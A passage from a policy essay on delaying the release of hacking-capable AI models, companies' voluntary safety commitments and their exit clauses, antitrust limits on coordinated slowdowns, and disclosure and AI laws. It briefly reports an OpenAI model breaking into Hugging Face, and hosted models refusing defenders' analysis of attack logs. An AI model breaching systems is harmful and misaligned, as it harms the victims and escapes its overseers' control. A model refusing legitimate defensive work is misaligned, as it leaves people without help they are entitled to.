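| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better AI model increases the attackers' lead, because defenders have more steps to complete and users install patches no faster than before. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best head start in the full model is 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be after an immediate public release.

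Anthropic released Fable 5 after 9 weeks and opened its wider vetting program after 26 weeks. The comparison is loose because the model has no option like Fable 5, which gives the public a new AI model but blocks its use for hacking.

The result that some head start is better than none held up fairly well. Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the success rates for four successive model upgrades, and a head start came out best in 80 to 95 percent of trials for each. The figure of 24 weeks is much less reliable. It falls to 12 with one flaw instead of two, and Glasswing's first partners had more than 10,000 serious flaws to deal with. The 24-week figure also depends on how much each week of delay costs the lab, which Landolt and colleagues chose themselves because no public data exist. They took the weekly success rates from five experts simulated by the language model GPT-5.1.

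The model's biggest gap is that it includes only one lab, so attackers stay a generation behind until that lab gives them access to its new AI model. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks into Glasswing. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but defenders keep a long head start only if those safeguards hold and no open model catches up.

### Objections to vetted access

Some critics think that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their models. In *Dario's weird race to the top*, the computer scientist Bau (2026) answered that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back even though the company was competing fiercely with OpenAI and could have made a lot of money by releasing it. Results from outside Anthropic support its claims about what the model can do, though they don't settle the company's motives. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox flaws, roughly ten times as many as with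 Opus 4.6.

Vetting also gives Anthropic and OpenAI power over everyone else's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) described how organizations lobbied for access. Glasswing's first partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could improve their products with a model that competitors outside the program didn't have. Commey points out that restricting access also protects a lab's subscription revenue and makes users dependent on the lab, so the lab may keep restrictions in place for longer than is best for society.

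Anthropic has responded by admitting more organizations and has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. Until one does, a company that is turned down has to appeal to the company that sells the model.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects firms that can afford expensive contracts, while the volunteers who run the small open-source projects those firms depend on have to cope with whatever the tools find. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and added $35 million in credits in August, partly for patching. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders in general.

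Credits pay for AI, but many projects mainly lack people to check and ship the patches. Commey's formula illustrates how slow patching hurts them. Suppose attackers need five and a half months to find a substitute, the middle of the measured lag for open models, and the lab never releases its model to the public. A company that repairs its software in 63 days on average finishes before attackers find a substitute about 73 percent of the time. A project that needs a year does so only 31 percent of the time, even if it gets access on the first day.

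Safeguards on public models can also block defenders who have no special access. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that classifiers cannot precisely separate attack from defense without also taking away much of a model's ability to write code. Hugging Face ran into the problem in July while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's model. Its staff wanted AI help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face recommended that companies keep the safeguards and that defenders have their own vetted model ready for work that hosted models refuse.

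## Written company commitments and their exits

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided how long defenders' head start would last, and either could have ended it at any time. A written promise might make restraint last longer, because competitors would know what to expect and critics could compare a company's conduct with what it promised. AI companies have signed or published several such promises since 2021, most of which have no legal force and carry no penalty if broken.

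### Four attempts

| Date | Document | Signers | What it asked about release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Partnership on AI's publication guidance | None, as it was advice | Consider possible harms before publishing |
| June 2022 | Deployment principles | Cohere, OpenAI, AI21 Labs | Publish rules against misuse and enforce them |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7 companies, later 16 | Test powerful new models before release |
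| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Withhold a model if its risks stay above a set limit |

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, the Partnership on AI, which had co-hosted the 2019 dinner on publication norms, advised authors to discuss possible harms in their papers, lab leaders to consider harms earlier, and conferences to review risky papers separately. It did not name any kind of result to withhold, so nobody could break the guidance simply by publishing. The same year, NeurIPS replaced its compulsory broader impact statement, introduced in 2020, with a checklist.

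The June 2022 principles were for companies that sell access to language models. Signers were to enforce rules against misuse, reduce harmful output, document known weaknesses and share what they learned. The principles suggested approving customers' applications before launch as one way to enforce the rules. OpenAI stopped requiring this approval within five months, shortly before it launched ChatGPT. Neither the change nor the launch broke a promise, because approval was only an example and the principles didn't cover when to release a model.

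Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised at the White House in July 2023 to have insiders and outsiders test new models for dangers, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then available. A company could still publish weights once it had considered the security risks, so Meta, which had released Llama 2 three days earlier, did not have to stop publishing weights.

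*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signers on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would also score zero. The scores may therefore understate what companies do, though competitors can't base their own restraint on precautions they can't see.

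The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went furthest. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The companies chose their own thresholds and were to publish them in a safety framework by a summit in Paris the following February. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 signers. Only three leading developers had published one before Seoul, so the commitments did lead more companies to publish frameworks.

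The companies' written commitments were often too vague to hold them to. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the level of ability at which the company would pause development, so those companies can release any model without breaking their Seoul promise.

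### What the chemical industry's code achieved

The chemical industry tried a code without penalties decades earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American industry association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and detailed management practices that its members had to adopt. But it did not have outsiders check their compliance in the early years, and it did not expel members who fell short.

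King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 plants had to report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than other companies, and in some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation and change little.

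Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013, complicate this result. One was consistent with it on pollution, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The other found that membership cut the likelihood of industrial accidents by 69 percent.

A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own workers and equipment and becomes widely known, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The company therefore gained by following the safety advice even if nobody enforced it. By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI code should do most to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as stolen weights, and least to prevent misuse whose victims have no connection with the company. Holding back a profitable model is more like cutting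 emissions than preventing an explosion.

Penalties may also affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four industry programmes and found that polluting companies joining to avoid scrutiny were less of a problem where the association expelled members who broke the rules. No AI commitment has had an expulsion procedure. Chemical companies also weren't racing each other to launch a product, so their experience may overstate what a code can do in AI.

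### What a company may do if a rival does not hold back

Several AI companies added a clause to their own frameworks that covers defection by others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) normally requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. For "Critical" capability it requires them during development too. But if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

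- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this.

The third condition requires a company to always do slightly more than the defector, which limits how far its safeguards can fall. In the public goods experiments, contributions declined because people gave slightly less than their partners. A company bound by this condition cannot start that kind of decline, but if the defector has almost no safeguards, the company could still reduce its own to very few.

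OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. An online post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it specifies little about the assurance OpenAI needs.

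The clause has remained in place through considerable change at OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a separate document for legal requirements, *Frontier Governance Framework*, and stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model broke into Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when it rated Astra "Critical" (*Path to Astra*). At the end of that month, it was still working on rules to codify its newer practices (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

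The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader exit. The company wrote that some precautions protect society only if every relevant developer takes them, so its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Under this wording, it is enough that others have not adopted similar rules, even if no competitor has released anything dangerous. Google DeepMind also set no conditions like OpenAI's on how far it could relax its precautions. A third version of the framework followed in September 2025.

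### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had the clearest promise to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

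Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8 and lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

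Anthropic's earlier policy had an exception that depended on what other developers did, although the company described the policy as applying regardless. Under a footnote added in October 2024, if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would also publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise without waiting for a rival to do so, while conceding that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

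Three narrower commitments about competitors took its place. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
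| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when keeping a promise to pause would put a company at the greatest disadvantage. One careless competitor is also enough to cancel the second commitment. If each of four competitors independently had a 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 66 percent chance that all four did. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

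Readers pointed out that the new text didn't make clear whether Anthropic could still pause. In April Anthropic (2026) added that it could, whenever it thought this appropriate. Five days later, and six weeks after dropping the old promise, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It delayed another model in November. Its most costly restraint thus came after it had stopped promising to pause, which suggests that the written promise was not what made it hold back. Those decisions don't show what it would do if a less careful competitor were about to overtake it.

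### Honest terms or a way out?

A company that expects to abandon a promise under pressure does better to say so in advance. Its competitors and the public then know what they can rely on, and the company can describe the conditions for abandoning the promise before it has a product waiting for release. Without an exit, some companies would refuse to sign, and others would sign and quietly look for a loophole. OpenAI's clause requires it to admit publicly that it has lowered its standards, which it might otherwise avoid doing.

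These clauses also come close to Bicchieri's definition of a norm, in which each member prefers to follow the rule if enough others do. Companies that publish their conditions show the others what counts as "enough". Anthropic's second commitment can also make it more careful, since it requires the company to match careful competitors.

The danger of the clause is that one company's defection releases all the others. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 5 percent chance per year of dropping its safeguards for its own reasons. If the others keep theirs when one defects, an average of 0.25 companies drop their safeguards each year. If one defection leads all five to drop them, the chance of that happening is 23 percent each year, and the average rises to 1.13. If a company wants to go ahead with a release, the clause also gives it a respectable reason to do so and a motive to interpret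 a competitor's safeguards unfavourably.

In theory, such a clause could prevent the first defection. A shop that promises to match any lower price discourages competitors from cutting theirs, because they would win few customers. In the same way, a company that expects others to follow its release has less to gain from going first. But OpenAI has to confirm the facts rigorously before it relaxes anything, which gives the defector more time alone in the market. An entrant that mainly wants attention may not care what OpenAI does afterwards.

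How a company's exit clause is written matters more than whether it has one. OpenAI can use its clause after an event that others can check, and must still keep its safeguards stricter than those of the company that defected. Google DeepMind can use its clause because other companies have failed to adopt similar measures, and the clause states no minimum level of safeguards. If companies must have exit clauses, OpenAI's kind should do less damage, provided that somebody outside the company can verify that the conditions have been met.

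In Qi's model, voluntary commitments can sustain a delay if they are public and others can detect a breach, which supports the emphasis on checking. Outside reviews therefore matter most for hosted models, whose safeguards a company could weaken without competitors noticing. Anthropic lets outside reviewers read its risk reports almost in full and comment publicly, but reviewing one company doesn't show what its competitors are doing.

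### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

Qi also shows how much two companies could gain in quality by agreeing to wait. In the model, a product's quality after *t* years of work is 1 − e^(−γt), where γ is the speed of improvement, and a company discounts later income at a rate *r*. A company with no competitor releases after

**(1/γ) × ln((γ + r)/r)**

years. If γ is 1 and *r* is 0.1, it waits 2.4 years, and quality reaches 91 percent of the maximum.

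If there is a competitor and whoever releases first wins 60 percent of the market, each company will go first as soon as 60 percent of the market with an early product is worth as much as 40 percent with a finished one. With the same numbers, this happens after about 0.7 years, when quality is only 51 percent, so even this modest advantage cuts the wait by more than two thirds.

Qi assumes that a better model is also a safer one. That may be true of a chatbot that makes things up, but a model that gets better at hacking becomes more dangerous. The result is about rushed products in general, and it doesn't establish how long a company should delay releasing a dangerous model.

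An agreement could remove the pressure to go first, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements. A company can legally hold back on its own, or because it has seen others do so, as long as they have no agreement, even an unspoken one. US courts treat a bare agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself. They judge many other forms of cooperation by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

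A safety rationale does not necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. European law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

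An informal norm is therefore legally safer than a signed pact, but the law also discourages conversations that would build trust. In 2019 OpenAI spoke privately with more than five groups about their unreleased copies of GPT-2. In September 2026 it revealed similar contacts with much larger competitors. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

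Three days before that report, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. He wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Constantin added that Amodei's request for a waiver from US competition law had no European equivalent, and that a US waiver would not protect the companies in Europe.

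Nine days after the essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Whether or not the allegation is true, the risk of such suits gives company lawyers a reason to advise against even useful talks.

### Guidance, exemptions and suspicion

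Lawyers mostly think companies can do more together than the companies fear. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Sharing test methods or warnings about attackers is much easier to defend than setting a common launch date.

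In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new abilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, the ordinary rule of reason would not protect a delay whose only benefit was safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts it quoted or give a count.

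In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The agencies were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower proposal in Congress, a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff backed in July. It would exempt AI companies that share information about threats, which could help them respond to attackers but would not let them agree on a delay.

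Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging," implying that the companies wanted to keep newcomers out. *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more regulation and an exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

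The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown agreed among the leaders would protect their position if it also bound the companies behind them, and price cartels have used similar arguments. But the two requests are compatible. A company that fears being overtaken would want either a law that binds everyone or permission to make an agreement, and would have little reason to care which came first. In Qi's model, the two goals conflict because each additional competitor makes early release more tempting.

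By November the companies were putting more weight on common rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. On November 30 OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, on which GPT-2 had once looked like a minor improvement. It did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

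## Turning practice into standards and law

A voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it, and AI companies included clauses in theirs that let them back out. A law can also bind companies that made no promise, and it can impose fines for violations. Whether it strengthens restraint depends on which part of the practice lawmakers put into the law and whether companies still follow the practice when they do.

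### Writing down the disclosure norm

In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organization, and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. They observed that vendors and researchers already followed "a variety of unwritten or informal guidelines", which some people did not know about and others ignored (Christey and Wysopal 2002).

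Under the draft, a vendor had to acknowledge a report within 7 days and try to fix the flaw within 30, or give specific reasons why it could not. Researchers were to allow more time if the vendor was acting in good faith. Once a fix was out, the vendor could ask for up to 30 more days before the researcher published details that would help attackers. Vendors had to credit researchers who followed the process, but could choose whether to credit those who did not.

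The draft lasted about a month. McWilliams (2002), in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*, reported that Christey and Wysopal withdrew it on March 18 because IETF members objected that it did not deal with technical protocols. Georgi Guninski, the researcher whom a BugTraq reader had criticized for giving Microsoft only four days, opposed the draft because he thought vendors would use it to call researchers irresponsible and distract attention from their own "buggyware".

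The contents were also in dispute. In December Christey wrote that even the 30 days' notice had been controversial, because some researchers wanted less and some vendors wanted more. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments. He knew of no body for "best human practices" that had the IETF's international reach and open process.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) filled part of the gap with two standards. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how a vendor investigates and fixes a flaw, and ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how it receives reports and publishes warnings. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Neither sets a number of days for fixing a flaw, the issue that had divided Christey's reviewers, so Project Zero could later shorten its deadlines without contradicting them.

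On September 2, 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) made part of the practice compulsory for civilian federal agencies by ordering them to publish policies for receiving reports about flaws in their internet-accessible systems. The agencies had 180 days to do so, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They had to state which systems researchers could test and how, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who acted in good faith.

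The directive supports the norm by limiting what an agency can do when it receives a report. The agency can ask the researcher to stay silent only for a reasonable, limited time. It also may not pass the report to the officials who decide which flaws the US government keeps for its own hacking.

### When the state must be told first

China's rules have nearly the opposite effect. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes regulations that took effect in September 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish attack code or exaggerate a flaw's severity.

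Much of this looks like coordinated disclosure, but researchers who obey the law can no longer set a deadline by threatening to publish an unfixed flaw.

The rules also give reports of a flaw to people who cannot fix it. The ministry shares the reports with the police and with China's national cybersecurity response team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the team's partners with access to the reports include an office of the Ministry of State Security (an intelligence agency) and a military contractor linked to a major hack of an American health insurer.

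Late in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in many programs, and privately told its maintainers, as the norm requires. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for failing to report the flaw to the ministry promptly.

It is harder to establish how much the rules have helped Chinese hackers. Microsoft noticed state-backed groups using more previously unknown flaws in 2022 and named the rules as a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, written before the rules took effect, accepted that they could allow opportunistic attacks but was more measured than the early commentary about stockpiling.

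The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires early reports, though about far fewer flaws. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, along with severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives three deadlines for an exploited flaw:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
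- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available

The report goes to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organizations supporting open-source software must report only to the extent that they help develop it.

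In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, 56 experts asked the EU to reconsider its disclosure requirements. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of agencies would hold a live list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. Even knowing that a flaw exists can help a skilled person find it. The experts wanted companies to report flaws only after a fix was public, and a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks. EFF, a digital-rights group that signed the letter, had already raised similar concerns.

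Suppose a product is on sale in all 27 member states. With ENISA, 28 bodies could then hold a report about it. If each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it before a fix was out, the chance of a leak would be

**1 − 0.999²⁸,**

or about 3 percent. For 50 such reports, the chance of at least one leak is about 75 percent. The 0.1 percent is invented, and a break-in at the shared platform could expose many reports at once, which the calculation ignores.

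Attackers already know about every flaw that manufacturers have to report, so an embargo protects users less than usual. An early warning can also help national teams defend hospitals or power companies before a fix exists. Still, a flaw that one criminal group is using becomes much more dangerous if many others learn about it.

The final law kept the 24-hour deadline, but in exceptional circumstances it lets the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it with the others. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows the team to hold back a sensitive report if passing it on would do more harm than good, labels restricting its use would not be enough, and at least one other condition applies, such as that the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours or that the report alone would let someone build an attack. A team that is helping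 to coordinate a disclosure may wait until those involved consent. ENISA ordinarily still gets the report without these delays.

Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform for filing reports was live by mid-September. ComplexDiscovery noted that, on the face of the text, fines cannot apply until December 11, 2027. From that date, the law will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, which is part of what researchers had spent years asking for.

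### Genetic engineering before anyone defected

Biologists sought formal rules much earlier in the life of their field. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to make this "recombinant DNA".

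In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

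About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines along these lines.

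No one is known to have broken the seven-month pause. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and the leading researchers knew one another. Those best placed to do the experiments first had signed the letter, so others had less reason to suspect a trick. Researchers also gave up little, because the letter covered only specific experiments and a meeting was already expected. When Leo Szilard asked physicists for restraint in 1939, he offered no such definite terms.

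The later rules were enforceable because a laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its public grants, which usually mattered more than one publication. Like Breit's committee, which had worked through journal editors, NIH could influence most American researchers without persuading each of them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding.

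Critics object that the Asilomar organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. In the same period, the Soviet Union secretly began using genetic engineering to develop weapons. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the issues went far beyond their technical competence. The guidelines also did not bind companies that took no federal money, such as Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded two months before the guidelines appeared.

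The meeting lasted less than four days, and a wider agenda might have prevented any agreement. But that doesn't explain why the public had so little part in the meeting. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which suggests that people outside the field could have contributed earlier.

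### AI laws and companies' own plans

American lawmakers first tried to regulate the release of AI models directly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 in the original RAISE Act, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with rules close to those in SB 53, a new California law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

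Illinois then passed SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. All three states require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A company can choose its own danger thresholds and decide what to do when a model reaches them. The laws require much of what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but they leave out the promise to withhold a model whose risks stay too high.

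Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois version, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3 used. Most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies must publish a report with each new model, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company also commits a violation if it breaches its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

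From January 2027, the law bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating such a model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement does not make release depend on whether the model is safe. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

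A framework can delay a release if the company has written such a delay into it. But the law also lets the company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any important change and a justification within 30 days. As the law is worded, a company could relax its rules, release a model under the new ones the same day and explain the change almost a month later, though it would attract criticism.

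Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked in its early years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits the most significant difference from California and New York. The auditors check whether a company has met the framework requirements. They do not approve individual releases and cannot replace a weak plan with a stricter one. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license such auditors, and that Virginia is studying the idea.

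Illinois and New York require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini explains that only the attorney general can seek fines under the Illinois and California laws, although California employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger.

The European Union has more power over releases, mostly through the AI Act rather than the code of practice published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signers set criteria for acceptable risk and must not release a model that fails them. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally before release,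 but don't have to wait for permission.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the fine could reach $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

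| Rule | Power to stop a release | Small developers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | Main duties start at $500 million in revenue | No ban or general exemption |
| New York, RAISE | None on safety grounds | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Only if a large developer has not filed its statement | As in California, with audits only for large developers | As in California |
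| EU code | Signers must apply their own risk criteria | Simpler ways for small firms to comply | Full safety chapter if the model poses systemic risk |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Duties depend mainly on the model | Fewer documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |

None of these rules forbids a company from publishing weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* text calls for security practices to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized transfer, which covers theft, not a developer's decision to publish. The EU code goes further and drops its security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But one company's release then lowers the standard for others, much as it can under the exit clauses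 in voluntary commitments.

The thresholds leave out many likely defectors. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

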